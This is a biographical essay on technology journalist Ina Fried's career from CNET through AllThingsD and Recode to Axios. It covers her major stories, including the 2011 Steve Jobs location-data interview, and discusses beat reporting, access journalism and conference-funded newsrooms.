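# Ina Fried's career in technology journalism, from CNET to Axios

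## Early reporting and ten years at CNET News.com, 1996 to 2010

Ina Fried is an American technology journalist and the chief technology correspondent of Axios, a news site that covers politics, business and technology. After finishing university in 1996, she wrote for two newspapers in Orange County, California, and for a financial wire service. In May 2000 she joined CNET News.com, the technology news site of CNET Networks, where she stayed for ten years. Late in 2010 she moved to All Things Digital (AllThingsD), the Dow Jones technology site that Kara Swisher and Walt Mossberg ran, and in January 2014 she went with them to their next site, Recode. Axios hired her in 2017, and she wrote its weekday technology newsletter, Login, until July 2023, when Axios replaced it with Axios AI+, a newsletter on artificial intelligence.

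Reporters in Fried's field mostly work on beats. A beat is a company, industry or subject that an editor assigns a reporter to follow continuously, and beats "form the backbone of a newsroom," according to Nieman Reports' *The Beat Goes On*. A reporter who has followed a company for three years can tell whether a plan is new or an old one renamed. Beats also help a newsroom get exclusives, which are stories or interviews that one outlet has before any other, because people inside a company are more likely to talk to a reporter they know. The drawback is that the reporter continues to depend on these people, who have interests of their own.

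### Training and first jobs

Fried told OutNW's *National Journalist Q&A* that she got the idea of journalism as a child actor on *Two Marriages*, a short-lived ABC drama. The script for one episode had the children start a neighborhood newspaper. She started a real one on the set, then others in elementary school and high school. She studied English with a focus on journalism at Miami University in Ohio from 1992 to 1996, according to *Ina Fried*, an entry in The Org's online staff directory.

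Fried got her roughest training as a crime reporter at the Plain Dealer, Cleveland's daily newspaper. In a 2014 essay for the journalism institute Poynter, she wrote that she still couldn't tell whether one editor there was "a sadist, a mentor or both." He would send her back to a murder victim's family for one more detail or photograph, and she cursed him as she drove there. But she credited him with teaching her to get every detail and "to be both humane and aggressive." Her first internships and jobs also showed her that writing quickly, being accurate and doing her homework came naturally to her, while writing features was harder.

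The essay also explains why she did not stay in crime reporting. She wrote that for several generations, journalists had started at a small paper, moved to a mid-sized one and eventually found a place to spend their careers writing or editing on a subject they chose. She saw that path closing. Police, courts and city hall had once been central to journalism, but she thought the industry no longer valued those beats and that anyone covering them would be one of many struggling to make a living. So she looked for the parts of journalism that were growing, identified online, business and technology journalism, and decided to work where the three overlapped. With each later move, she tried to join whichever outlet she thought was doing its kind of work best.

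Her argument, written in 2014, when the decline of the newspaper city desk was plain to everybody, is more about livelihood than vocation (she said she found all kinds of stories worth telling). People tend to remember their careers as more planned than they were, but her early jobs fit the argument. She wrote for the Orange County Business Journal and the Orange County Register, and then, as the World Economic Forum's *Ina Turpen Fried* also records, she covered computer chips for Bridge News, a financial wire service that sold fast, continuous market news to subscribers. That job combined business and technology and suited a reporter who wrote quickly and accurately, but it didn't give her a general readership on the web.

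### CNET and the order of her beats

Fried joined CNET News.com in May 2000, according to HBO Max's *Ina Fried*, a biography for a later television series. She remembers arriving at the peak of the dot-com boom, when a company's shares could soar because it mentioned a new website. She had chosen to cover technology because the field was growing, but the Nasdaq index had peaked two months before she arrived, and she and her colleagues were soon covering the collapse.

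Roush (2020), in *Covering the tech boom at CNET, and learning about tech coverage*, quoted Fried's fond account of a modest newsroom on Battery Street in San Francisco where she learned "just by listening over the cubicle walls." Many people outside the technology world had never heard of CNET. Some thought its reporters were calling from CNN, and the reporters did not always correct them right away. The site was highly regarded within the technology world, and Adweek reported that it won the 2004 National Magazine Award for general excellence online.

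Besides publishing news, CNET tested and reviewed products in its own labs, including products from some of the companies Fried reported on. Over the years it added podcasts, how-to guides and software downloads because, as one of its editors told Columbia Journalism Review (2011), people who come only to research a purchase "buy a TV once every three years." The broadcasting group CBS bought the company in 2008 for $1.8 billion and owned it during Fried's last two years there.

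Fried changed beats several times at CNET. The fullest list is in Kara Swisher's announcement that AllThingsD had hired Fried, reprinted by Talking Biz News. From 2000 she wrote about handheld gadgets, including early attempts by Kyocera and others to combine a Palm Pilot with a phone. She covered Apple for four years and led CNET's reporting on the merger of Hewlett-Packard and Compaq. Her last beat at CNET was Microsoft, which took up most of her attention by 2008. In February 2010 she also went to Vancouver to cover the Winter Olympics, which Worth's *Ina Fried* lists among her main stories.

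Fried published most of her Microsoft reporting in Beyond Binary, a CNET blog. Some accounts date the blog to 2000, but that is probably the year she joined CNET, since the blog covered Microsoft and she was writing about gadgets in 2000. The blog was running by August 2008, when Metro Weekly's *Ina Fried* quoted its biographical note, in which she joked that she had changed beats several times at CNET and "changed genders once."

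### Hewlett-Packard and Compaq

Hewlett-Packard announced in September 2001 that it would buy Compaq, a rival maker of personal computers, in a deal then worth about $25 billion. Walter Hewlett, the son of one of HP's founders, opposed it, as did the Packard Foundation. A proxy fight followed, in which each side campaigned for shareholders' votes with full-page newspaper advertisements and websites. PBS's *Disputed merger deal* reports that the Hewlett and Packard families and organizations held 18 percent of the shares, banks, retirement funds and other large institutions held 57 percent, and individual investors held the other 25 percent. If the whole family block voted no and everybody else voted, HP's chief executive, Carly Fiorina, needed roughly 61 percent of the remaining shares to win.

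Fiorina claimed victory after the March 2002 vote on HP's purchase of Compaq, but Hewlett said the result was too close to call. He sued, accusing her of buying votes and exaggerating the deal's benefits to investors, and lost. The deal was approved with 51 percent in favor, 48 percent against and 1 percent abstaining, according to the official count in Pinsent Masons' *HP Compaq deal finally approved*. By then HP's falling share price had cut the value of the purchase to about $18 billion.

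Fried led CNET's coverage of the HP merger fight, an eight-month dispute in which both camps were trying to persuade the same readers. *HP believes it has won the merger vote*, a note from the news service of the British law firm Pinsent Masons, quoted CNET as writing that "anywhere from one-third to two-thirds of HP workers oppose the deal," depending on whose surveys one believed. The quotation carries no byline, so Fried may not have written it herself, but it was part of the coverage she led. It is good beat reporting either way, because CNET gave readers the whole range instead of picking one camp's figure. It also turned attention from the shareholders voting on the deal to the employees who would have to make the combined company work.

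### The byline, the worm and the awards

In June 2003 her byline changed to Ina Fried. She had transitioned from male to female at work, as other CNET employees had before her, but none of them had worked in the newsroom or in a public-facing job. Journalists learn to keep themselves out of the story, and she wrote in the Poynter essay that her biggest fear was less that CNET would fire her than that she would find it "impossible to keep the conversation about others." Instead, coming out brought her closer to colleagues and to people at the companies she covered, though for a couple of years she spent a good deal of energy on how others saw her. In 2008 she told Metro Weekly that her unfriendly e-mail came mostly from readers with strong feelings about Apple or Microsoft.

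Two months after the byline changed, she was reporting on MSBlast, one of the largest computer security failures of the decade. MSBlast was a worm, a program that copies itself across a network without anyone opening a file. It exploited a hole in Windows that let attackers break in remotely. CRN's *Happy Anniversary MSBlast* reports that the worm appeared on August 11, 2003, just 26 days after Microsoft released a fix, and still hit nearly 10 million victims by Microsoft's count.

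Lemos (2003), in *Hacker code could unleash Windows worm*, reported for CNET on July 25 that a Chinese group had released working code for attacking the flaw, and that researchers expected a worm as soon as that weekend. The worm appeared 17 days after the report. CNET therefore had a staff reporter following the flaw well before the outbreak, and when it came the newsroom could explain both how the worm spread and why so many machines were vulnerable. For that work, the Society of Professional Journalists gave Fried and colleagues its 2003 Sigma Delta Chi award for deadline reporting in the independent category. TVTechnology, in *SJP announces recipients of 2003 Sigma Delta Chi Awards*, reported 49 winners from more than 1,350 entries across all categories.

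Her other honors from the CNET years include a Maggie Award from the Western Publications Association and three appearances on a NewsBios list of the 30 most influential business journalists under 30. In 2005 the Northern California chapter of the Society of Professional Journalists gave her two awards, a shared one for breaking news and another for feature writing, which she later said had been hard for her.

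She was also active in NLGJA, then called the National Lesbian and Gay Journalists Association. Her first contact with the group, at its 2000 convention in San Francisco, left her feeling unsupported, and she stayed away until she had transitioned. She returned in 2003 or 2004, having decided that the association should support transgender journalists "whether [NLGJA] was ready or not," and found that others had already done much of the work. She chaired its task force on transgender members and joined another that pressed newsrooms for fair and accurate coverage. She served on the national board, as secretary and then as vice president for print and new media, until the 2008 convention, where the association gave her two service awards. That year she told Metro Weekly that she especially liked going on television and radio as an expert in her field, because young people could then see a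 transgender person known for something other than being transgender. NLGJA inducted her into its Hall of Fame in 2016, and NLGJA's *Ina Fried* (2016) lists the HP merger and Bill Gates's turn to philanthropy among her top stories.

### Covering Microsoft

On June 15, 2006, Microsoft announced that its co-founder Bill Gates would work full time for two more years and then step back. Ray Ozzie became chief software architect, and Craig Mundie took charge of research and strategy. Microsoft broke the news at a news conference, so Fried had no head start on other reporters. Her advantage came over the next two years, because readers needed to know who would make Microsoft's technical decisions after Gates, and that could not be settled on the day of the announcement. Gates left his daily role on June 27, 2008, at 52. He stayed on as chairman and adviser and gave most of his time to his foundation,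 then the wealthiest in the world, as KPBS's *Gates Retires from Daily Role at Microsoft* (2008) reported. Fried kept up with him afterward and interviewed him for Axios in 2017.

A smaller episode from 2008 shows more clearly how a large company deals with the reporter assigned to it. One Laptop per Child, a nonprofit, made a cheap computer called the XO for schoolchildren in poor countries. It ran Linux, a free rival to Windows, with an interface designed for children called Sugar. Microsoft wanted the XO to run Windows, but people in the industry had said Windows was too bloated for so small a machine, and that spring critics had accused the company of doctoring pictures of the XO running it. Because of these doubts, a Microsoft employee visited Fried and lent her an XO.

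Fried asked an eight-year-old named Ella to compare an XO laptop running Windows with one running Linux and Sugar. Ella found the Windows machine "a little bit easier to use" but would have taken the Linux one home, because she liked its games and found it "funner." Windows ran a little faster on the XO than Fried had expected. She published an article, a short video and photographs. In the article, she warned that governments could not simply give schools laptops without training teachers and preparing the schools.

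The employee answered the same day on a Microsoft blog, in a post titled *A Little Zippier*, Fried's kindest phrase about the product. To his credit, he also reported Ella's preference, joked that he should have loaded Barbie software before handing over the machine, and agreed with Fried about training. The exchange was friendly and useful to both sides. Fried got hardware that few reporters had, and Microsoft got independent confirmation that Windows ran on the XO. Nothing suggests that the loan softened her article, but Microsoft chose the moment, the machine and the reporter, and within hours it was using her words as publicity.

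The same trade took place on a much larger scale in 2010, over Windows Phone 7. Microsoft had fallen far behind Apple and Google in smartphone software and was starting again from scratch. In March, SiliconANGLE (2010) recommended a post by Fried with a candid video in which Microsoft's Charlie Kindel demonstrated the new system. By June she had a behind-the-scenes series. According to Engadget's *Behind the scenes with Microsoft's Windows Phone 7 team* (2010), Microsoft let CNET into the engineering group to listen in on meetings with phone makers and watch the arguments and celebrations.

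The exclusive access yielded little that a rival would have called news. Engadget noted that the report contained no phones, dates or prices. The report did explain how such a product is finished. Zeman (2010), in *Microsoft's Windows Phone 7 Nearing Final Build*, summarized CNET's account that the core software was done and that Microsoft expected to spend a few more weeks tuning it for different hardware and improving battery life. Phones would not reach shops until the holiday season. Terry Myerson, the vice president in charge of engineering, explained that the mobile carriers "take all the burden of support calls" and of selling the phone, so they want the software months ahead to learn it.

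Myerson was also frank about the product's prospects. He considered the system a first release and said that catching up with competitors would take a long time and several more versions, though he expected the first to have plenty of happy customers. Executives seldom say that in a press release. His candor is the best argument for this kind of reporting, since he was talking to someone who had watched the work and would have known if he was bluffing. However, Microsoft chose what to show, and showed it about four months before it needed customers. When the company finished the software that September, Microsoft's *Windows Phone 7 clears the last big milestone* (2010) led its list of early praise with a line from CNET that called the system "elegant."

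Windows Phone never caught up, but the series helped Fried's career. Swisher hired Fried a few months later to cover mobile phones for AllThingsD, and cited the series as proof that Fried, who covered Microsoft for CNET, already knew the field.

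## Covering mobile phones at AllThingsD and Recode, 2010 to 2017

Swisher and Mossberg, who had both become well known at the Wall Street Journal, started the D conference in 2003 to interview technology executives on stage, and they added the AllThingsD website in 2007. Dow Jones, the Journal's publisher, owned the site but let the founders run it. They described it as a "small online start-up," according to Social Media Today's *Who does Kara Swisher work*. Each of the site's main writers had a titled section, and Fried's, Mobilized, covered phones and the wireless business.

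When she announced the hiring, Swisher acknowledged that Fried had not worked "solely on mobile" at CNET but said Fried had written about phones since 2000, Talking Biz News reported. Fried's years covering Apple and Microsoft probably mattered as much. Both companies had built their businesses on personal computers and were now competing with Google over phones, so a reporter who knew them already knew much of the new beat.

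Fried told NLGJA that she covered wireless devices of all kinds, "even some phones of average intelligence." The beat was growing fast. In December 2010 Andy Rubin, who ran Android at Google, said that 172 phones used the software, which was less than three years old, as Boulton reported in *Andy Rubin Shows Motorola Tablet Running Android Honeycomb* (2010). As smartphones replaced the PC as the industry's main product, Fried had to follow handset makers, phone carriers, app developers and the lawyers who fought over patents.

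Part of Fried's job was using the phones she covered. At the D conference in 2012 she was carrying an HTC One X, a Nokia Lumia 900 and an iPhone 4s, which ran three rival operating systems. She had recently reported that HTC was having trouble getting the One X through customs. She told Jacobowitz (2012), in *D10*, that she had sent in that story from her laptop using the One X's data connection.

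### The Jobs interview of April 2011

On April 20, 2011, two researchers, Alasdair Allan and Pete Warden, announced that iPhones and 3G iPads were recording locations in a hidden file. Allan and Warden (2011) found that a typical file held tens of thousands of timestamped coordinates, going back about a year to the release of Apple's iOS 4 software. The file was unencrypted, and the device copied it to any computer the owner synced with. Allan and Warden also released a program that let owners see their own entries on a map.

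The two researchers told people not to panic, because they had no evidence that the file was leaving its owner's possession. Mikko (2011) added in *Actually, iPhone Sends Your Location to Apple Twice a Day*, on the blog of the security firm F-Secure, that ordinary apps could not open the file on the phone. But anyone with access to the owner's computer could read the copy stored there.

Apple (2011) replied on April 27 with ten questions and answers, and began by flatly denying that it was tracking anyone's iPhone. A phone can take several minutes to find its position from GPS satellites alone, but can do it in seconds if it already has the positions of nearby Wi-Fi hotspots and cell towers. Apple had therefore built a large database of these positions using anonymous readings from tens of millions of iPhones, and each phone downloaded the part it was likely to need. Apple said that the researchers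 had found this downloaded part, and that some of the hotspots and towers in it were more than a hundred miles from the phone.

Apple also admitted to two bugs. Phones were storing up to a year of this data when Apple thought seven days was enough, and they sometimes kept downloading it after the owner switched off Location Services. The company promised an update within weeks that would shrink the file, stop copying it to computers and delete it whenever Location Services was off. It said the next major release would also encrypt the file.

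Apple's explanation of the file was plausible, but it did not remove the worry. A phone downloaded data about the area it was in, so a year of downloads roughly showed where its owner had been, even if no entry gave the owner's exact position.

Steve Jobs, Apple's chief executive, who was on medical leave, gave Fried a phone interview on the day Apple published its answers. Phil Schiller, who ran marketing, and Scott Forstall, who ran iPhone software, joined the call. Fried first posted excerpts, then an edited transcript with ten questions. *Steve Jobs "iSpy" Interview* (2011) reproduces the transcript.

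She began by asking how Apple balanced the usefulness of location data against its sensitivity. Jobs answered that Apple never used location without consent, and that the hotspots and towers in the file "are not telling you anything about your location." When she asked what the company had learned, Forstall conceded that it had to be "even more careful about what files are on the phone." Jobs blamed the industry for failing to educate people, who had then "jumped to a lot of wrong conclusions." He also said Apple would testify before Congress. Fried asked about Android too, where even an app that reported battery life might want access to the phone's dialer and location. Jobs replied that Apple had been first to make every app ask permission.

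Fried's best questions were about the eighth answer in Apple's written statement, which said the company was collecting anonymous traffic data from iPhones for a future service. She reminded Jobs that he had spoken about the importance of full disclosure at the D conference a year earlier, and asked whether people should get to choose whether to take part in such projects. Jobs said they could turn Location Services off. She asked whether traffic was the only use Apple had in mind. He said it was all Apple would mention until it had something to announce. She pointed out that he had not ruled out other uses, and he still did not rule them out, which readers could not have learned from the written statement.

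Fried did not challenge Jobs's claim, at least in the edited version of the interview, that the data revealed nothing about a phone's location. If that were true, it is hard to see how the data helped the phone work out where it was. Senator Al Franken raised this point two weeks later, when Apple's Bud Tribble appeared before his subcommittee on privacy. Franken read out what Jobs had told Fried, then Apple's written statement that the data helped an iPhone "rapidly and accurately calculate its location," and said that they could not both be true.

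Elmer-DeWitt (2011), in *Sen. Al Franken vs. Apple’s ‘Bud’ Tribble*, thought that Franken had confused the huge database Apple kept with the small part of it on each phone. Tribble answered that the phone combined the list of towers and hotspots with data on which ones it could currently pick up. But Elmer-DeWitt added that this would not comfort an unfaithful husband whose wife had mapped his iPhone's file and found that he had spent the weekend in the city, not in the country with his golfing friends. Tribble (2011) said in his prepared statement, *Testimony of Dr. Guy “Bud” Tribble*, that the file had never logged each time a phone passed a hotspot, and that Apple had released the promised update on May 4.

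The interview mattered mainly because it put Jobs on the record in his own words, which a senator could then compare with the company's prepared statement. It contained less news than its fame suggests. MacRumors' *Steve Jobs Interviewed on Location Tracking Issues* (2011) noted that Jobs repeated much of the written statement and offered "a bit more perspective." But it was an exclusive with the most sought-after executive in the industry, and Daring Fireball's *Jobs, Schiller, and Forstall Talk to Mobilized About Location Data and* (2011) called it a "nice scoop." Fried got a second article from the same day, in which Schiller discussed the long-delayed white iPhone 4.

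AllThingsD's history with Jobs very likely helped her get the call. D was the only conference where he regularly gave public one-on-one interviews, according to MacRumors' *Liveblog* (2012). Fried had written live updates for CNET from his June 2010 appearance there, as Elmer-DeWitt noted in *Steve Jobs live (sort of) at D8* (2010). That may be why she could quote his views on disclosure back to him. Apple chose a reporter who knew the subject and a day that suited the company, as Microsoft had done with its borrowed laptop three years before.

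### Apple against Samsung

Apple accused Samsung of copying the iPhone, and the jury in their first patent trial reached its verdict in August 2012. Fried reported the verdict while the court was still reading it out. At 7:03 p.m. Eastern time, WGBH's *Apple emerges victorious in patent trial against Samsung* (2012) cited her as reporting that many, though not all, of Samsung's phones had infringed Apple's patents. Four minutes later, WGBH reported damages of more than $1 billion.

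In March 2013 the judge threw out $450 million of the $1.05 billion award to Apple because of errors in the jury's form. In April she found an error of her own and reduced the rejected amount to $400 million, covering 13 products. A new jury sat for six days that November and awarded Apple $290 million for those products, about three quarters of what Apple had asked for. This brought the total Samsung owed to more than $900 million. Fortune's *The verdict is in Samsung owes Apple another 290 million* (2013) took its figure for the total from Fried, who got it from sources in the courtroom.

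A second trial between Apple and Samsung, over newer phones, opened in San Jose in the spring of 2014. Fortune's *Apple v. Samsung II* (Elmer-DeWitt, 2014) put Fried first on a list of technology reporters to follow on Twitter for news from the courtroom. It also recommended her guide to the patents at issue. A guide like this is less prestigious than an interview with Jobs but probably more useful, since few readers would have known which features the two companies were fighting over.

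Brian Love, a law professor at Santa Clara, had called the 2012 verdict the best case Apple could have hoped for. By 2014 he saw "almost a marketing aspect" in Apple's lawsuits, a way to tell customers that everybody else was copying it. In that year's trial, Apple won about $120 million of the $2 billion it sought, and Samsung won one of its own two claims, as Bloomberg reported in *Big Blue Veteran Leads Apple-Samsung Patent Jury* (2014).

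### Conferences as a business

Conferences helped pay for this reporting. Re/code's *Code Conference* lists ticket prices for the May 2014 event, the first that Swisher and Mossberg held under their new site's name. A standard ticket cost $6,500, bringing a spouse cost another $1,500, and the event sold out. The old D conference had room for about 500 people. At that size, full-price tickets would have brought in up to $3.25 million before costs, although speakers and the press would not have paid. Outside investors had put an estimated $10 million to $15 million into the whole company.

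Guests paid to see speakers such as the chief executives of Microsoft, Intel, Netflix and Uber and a co-founder of Google. Any journalist in the room could quote what was said on stage, but Recode banned audio and video recording and claimed ownership of full transcripts.

Fried co-produced the D: Dive Into Mobile conference at AllThingsD and then produced its successor, Code/Mobile, at Recode, according to the World Economic Forum. Mossberg and Swisher opened the first Dive Into Mobile in San Francisco on December 6, 2010, soon after hiring her. Andy Rubin, Google's mobile chief, showed a prototype Motorola tablet there running an unreleased version of Android, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Google’s mobile chief Andy Rubin talks Apple, Google maps, shows off tablet* (2010).

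By 2014 the guest list had spread well beyond phone makers. *Code/Mobile Adds Instagram Founders, YouTube Star Michelle Phan, Motorola’s Osterloh, Rakuten’s Mikitani* (2014) announced speakers from T-Mobile, YouTube, WhatsApp and the airline Virgin America for that October. Recode later added the payments company Stripe and two mobile search start-ups. It boasted in *Code/Mobile to Feature CEOs from Stripe, Quixey and URX* (2014) that the previous year's guests had included Waze before Google bought it and WhatsApp before Facebook's bid. This is fair evidence of good judgment, since beat reporters are supposed to spot such companies early. Recode also expanded its reporting staff, hiring Dawn Chmielewski from the Los Angeles Times in March 2014, as Roush reported in *Chmielewski joins Re/code as second mobile reporter* (2014).

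Fried defended the arrangement in an interview with the Windy City Times that fall. She called the conferences "live journalism" and an extension of the site's reporting. She said anyone who wanted to do good journalism needed "a business model that pays for it," and she admired Swisher and Mossberg for being entrepreneurs while keeping to journalism's ethical standards.

A site that sells expensive tickets to see famous executives has a reason to stay on good terms with them, because they can decline its invitations, but its reporters are supposed to write about the same people without fear. The conflict is stronger for a reporter who also produces the event, since she needs the people she covers to appear on stage. Even the cheerful exchange in 2012 about Fried's three phones shows how close the two sides had become. Jacobowitz, who worked in marketing at the phone chip maker Qualcomm,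 asked her the questions at AllThingsD's own party for Qualcomm's corporate blog. Two years later, Qualcomm's chief executive spoke at the Code Conference.

The journalists and the executives depended on each other. In *The Golden God*, a chapter of her memoir, Swisher described how she and Mossberg got Jobs and Bill Gates to appear together in 2007. Mossberg had deep relationships with both men and was an important judge of their products. He asked Jobs first, because he expected Gates to agree at once and Jobs to play hard to get. As soon as both had accepted, she and Mossberg put out a press release to make it harder for either to back out. So executives had their own reasons to stay on good terms with Mossberg, which gave him more freedom than an ordinary event organizer or a less well-known reporter would have had.

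The founders dealt with conflicts of interest mainly through disclosure. On AllThingsD, Swisher's *15 Billion More Reasons to Worry About Facebook* (2007) carried a link to an ethics statement beside her name. Swisher particularly needed one because her wife, Megan Smith, was a senior executive at Google until President Obama made her the country's chief technology officer in 2014. Fried told the Windy City Times that everybody has ties and that Swisher had pioneered being very clear about them. "We didn't stop covering Google," she said, adding that Recode would not stop covering the United States either.

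Disclosure works well for a marriage, because readers can take it into account when they read a story about Google. It works less well for a conference, because readers can see who was on stage and what the interviewers asked, but not whether a reporter dropped or softened a story to keep a speaker. Fried's record is somewhat reassuring, since she pressed Jobs on traffic data when AllThingsD had good reason to want him back.

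### From Dow Jones to Vox Media

In September 2013 Swisher and Mossberg failed to agree on a new contract with Dow Jones, and AllThingsD closed at the end of the year. They opened Recode on January 2, 2014, with the whole AllThingsD team, including Fried. The founders kept majority ownership, gave shares to the staff and sold minority stakes to NBCUniversal and Windsor Media, an investment firm. Fried told the Windy City Times that NBC was a great partner but "not our owner." She was proud that Recode was adding reporters and editors while other newsrooms were trying to do more with less.

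Recode's staff grew from 23 to 44, but its audience stayed small, at about 1.5 million regular visitors a month. The Verge, Vox Media's technology site, had eight times the traffic. Vox Media bought Recode in May 2015, less than a year and a half after it opened. Fried explained in the Poynter essay that she had chosen her employers partly for their business sense. Recode had run a sold-out conference but still needed a larger company behind it. Leaving Dow Jones also affected the archive of Fried's work. Swisher said in 2022 that most of AllThingsD's work had become unavailable, although Dow Jones had agreed to preserve it.

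Fried kept her standing after the sale. She was a senior editor at Recode and often appeared on CNBC and National Public Radio. The Advocate, an LGBT magazine, had named her one of the 50 most influential LGBT people in media in 2014. When NLGJA put her in its Hall of Fame in July 2016, it called her "one of the nation's top tech journalists" and listed the Jobs interview among her career highlights. Fried was a former NLGJA officer, but any technology reporter would have wanted the stories it listed.

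She had also decided how much her identity should figure in her work. She told the Windy City Times that she was neither an activist nor a reporter on LGBT issues. She would write about those issues when they involved technology, and she encouraged colleagues to do the same "so it doesn't have to be me." She left Recode for Axios in 2017.

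## Joining Axios and writing the Login newsletter, 2017 to 2023

Axios was reported to have hired Fried on January 28, 2017, ten days after the site went online. Jim VandeHei, Mike Allen and Roy Schwartz, all formerly of the political news site Politico, had founded it the year before and named it after the Greek for "worthy." It launched two days before Donald Trump's inauguration with a staff of more than 50, according to its launch-day newsletter (Axios, 2017). The founders wanted to cover the overlap between politics, business and technology. Their advertisement for a Silicon Valley reporter described the job as covering "the collision of government policy and the world's most important technology companies" and required good sources at companies such as Uber, Apple, Facebook and Google (Poynter, 2016).

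Axios's founders started with $10 million from investors that included NBC News and Emerson Collective, Laurene Powell Jobs's company. They gave most of the journalism away and sold advertising, much of it in the newsletters. They planned a conference business from the start, as Recode had. Cox Enterprises bought Axios for $525 million in 2022, and the founders stayed on to run it, Nieman Lab (2024) reported. It was the third time a larger company had bought the newsroom Fried worked for, after CBS bought CNET and Vox Media bought Recode.

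As chief technology correspondent, Fried had no conventional beat. Roush (2017) reported in *Axios Media hires Ina Fried as chief tech correspondent* that she had told TechCrunch she would take the biggest technology stories of the day, whether a new phone or a political change that affected the industry, and briefly explain what they meant. "That doesn't mean dumbing it down," she said. "It means explaining how it matters." The job suited Fried, who had always found writing quickly easier than writing features. The risk was that she could not know every company as well as a beat reporter knows one, but she had already spent years covering Apple and Microsoft and drew on that knowledge from the first week.

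### The first issue and the last

Axios (2017) sent out the first issue of Login on Monday, March 13. It had items on Intel's plan to buy the Israeli company Mobileye for about $15 billion and on who might fill an empty seat at the Federal Communications Commission. Fried's own reporting was about Uber, whose management was in turmoil. Sources told her that the company had nevertheless just had its best week ever for trips in the United States. She explained that Lyft was not a credible alternative in many cities and that riders loved their drivers.

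The lead item was an e-mail interview with Bill Gates, so Fried could not press him on the spot as she had pressed Jobs. Login printed what it called Gates's "three main points," which were about foreign aid and energy research, virtual reality, and his role at Microsoft. The answer that mattered most three years later was only in the fuller transcript Login linked to, Axios' *Bill Gates on Trump, VR and his role at Microsoft*. Fried had asked how worried he was about American budget cuts, given his warnings about a global outbreak of disease. Gates said the world still needed a warning and response system, better disease surveillance, more trained medical staff and more money for research.

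In Login's last issue, which Axios (2023) sent on July 14 before renaming the newsletter Axios AI+, Fried went back to the interview. She called Gates's remarks on artificial intelligence and pandemics "quite prescient" but noted that he had also touted virtual and augmented reality, which had "yet to live up to the hype." She admitted that Login had "spilled a lot of ink" over 5G, the newest generation of mobile networks, which had still not become the game changer its backers promised.

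Few journalists list their misses in a farewell, and she deserves credit for doing so. But her memory of the interview was slightly inaccurate. Gates had said only that Microsoft's work in cloud computing and AI was "really exciting," and that AI was one of several possible next frontiers, which was more enthusiasm than prediction. He was also more cautious about virtual reality than she remembered. He thought full immersion made it "impractical for daily life" and expected more from augmented reality, which overlays information on what a person sees. His pandemic warning, the best of his predictions, did not appear in the issue she said contained it.

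Fried did not say why Login had treated 5G as so important. One likely reason is that the phone makers, chip makers and carriers she had covered for six years all had 5G products or services to sell.

### Smart Brevity, item by item

Axios's house format, Smart Brevity, uses short items with bold signposts so that readers can quickly find the news, the reason to care and the doubts. The Login issue of November 19, 2018, sent the morning after HBO showed an interview with Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, uses nearly every device in the format (Axios, 2018).

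In its first item, headed "1 big thing," Fried asks why Apple, so proud of protecting privacy, takes billions of dollars from Google to make Google's search engine the default on its devices. "Why it matters" gives her argument in two sentences. Apple likes to point out that it makes money from products, not from its customers' information, but Google pays only because it makes even more from those customers. "What they're saying" has Cook's defense. Under "Between the lines," Fried interprets that defense and tells readers where to find the setting for a different search engine. Three bullets follow, on Cook's phone habits, his 4 a.m. alarm and his belief that regulation of the industry was inevitable. "Go deeper" links to video clips.

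The second and third items come from the same visit to Apple. Cook says he worries less about machines thinking like people than about people thinking like machines, and he demonstrates a gardening app on a soccer field. Fried then describes the lab where Apple measures how many calories people burn, with data from more than 12,000 participants. The fourth item, by her colleague Kia Kokalitcheva, reports that Airbnb would remove about 200 listings in Israeli settlements in the West Bank and notes, under "Yes, but," that other travel companies still did business there. The fifth cites a poll in which 63 percent of Americans said they slept with their phone in or next to the bed. The sixth lists events, job changes and other outlets' stories, including one from CNET, and the seventh is a joke.

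A busy reader could get through all this in a few minutes and usually tell which sentences were news and which were Fried's judgment. Labels such as "Why it matters" also discipline the writer, who has to decide why a story is important before filling them in.

The losses are harder to spot. Cook's view on regulation, which Axios had put in a headline the day before, is in the same list as his gym routine. Fried also doesn't answer his defense of taking Google's money. Private browsing and tracking prevention limit what Google can learn as people move around the web, but Google still receives whatever they type into its search box, which is what it pays Apple for. Fried could have made room to say so by cutting the detail about the alarm clock. Four of the five main items, including the poll, came from Axios's own television series, so the issue was partly an advertisement for it.

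Lyz Lenz went much further in Columbia Journalism Review, though she was writing about Axios's longer weekend newsletters, not Login. She saw in them "a steamrolling of nuance in favor of sounding smart at a cocktail party." Her best example was an issue on the financial crisis, in which Axios wrote that many young adults no longer thought it wise or necessary to own a house or car, but left out their lower pay, greater debt and the cost of housing.

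Megan Swiatkowski, a spokeswoman for Axios, told Lenz that the newsletters were objective, high-quality journalism. Nicholas Johnston, the editor in chief, said more bluntly in a leaked recording of a staff meeting that Axios was on HBO and its critics were not. That remark did little to answer the criticism, but Axios has argued more convincingly elsewhere that being brief is "respectful of your time and intelligence."

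Lenz's criticism applies to Login when an item contains an argument or an interview, as the missing pandemic answer shows. Axios can reply that readers could open the full Gates transcript with one click. The strength of that reply depends on how many people click, a figure Axios declined to give Lenz for the weekend newsletters.

### Tim Cook and "Axios on HBO"

Fried could ask follow-up questions on "Axios on HBO," Axios' documentary and interview series for the cable network. Apple let her and Mike Allen into its ring-shaped headquarters in Cupertino to interview its CEO, Tim Cook, a rare visit for journalists, according to Axios' *Apple CEO Tim Cook calls new regulations "inevitable"* (2018).

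AppleInsider published much of the exchange question by question. Fried first asked Cook how concerned he was that companies such as Facebook and Google were gathering data on Apple's devices. Cook said privacy was a core value at Apple and called the choice between privacy and profits a false one. Fried then asked about Google's payments: "If you really want the user to be totally free, why take that money?" Cook said that Google's search engine was the best and that Apple had built in controls to protect people, but conceded that "it is not a perfect thing."

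In the question that made headlines, Allen said there was broad support for more federal regulation of technology and asked Cook whether it was inevitable. Cook said he was not a big fan of regulation and generally trusted markets, "but we have to admit when the free market's not working." He said it had not worked here and that some regulation was inevitable.

This was less of a change than it sounded. Allen had used the word "inevitable" before Cook did, and Fortune (2018) pointed out that Cook had told Recode and MSNBC earlier that year that things had gone beyond self-regulation. Apple also had little to lose by supporting privacy rules, because its rivals depended far more on personal data. Fried seems to have recognized this, since she told Cheddar that Cook was very much on the offensive despite the tough questions. Her own question made fewer headlines but was better, because it concerned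 something Apple itself was doing and could stop.

Cook also predicted that within a few years people wouldn't be able to imagine life without augmented reality, according to 9to5Mac's *Tim Cook talks search deals w/ Google, privacy in tech*. Less than five years later, Fried put augmented reality on her list of disappointments.

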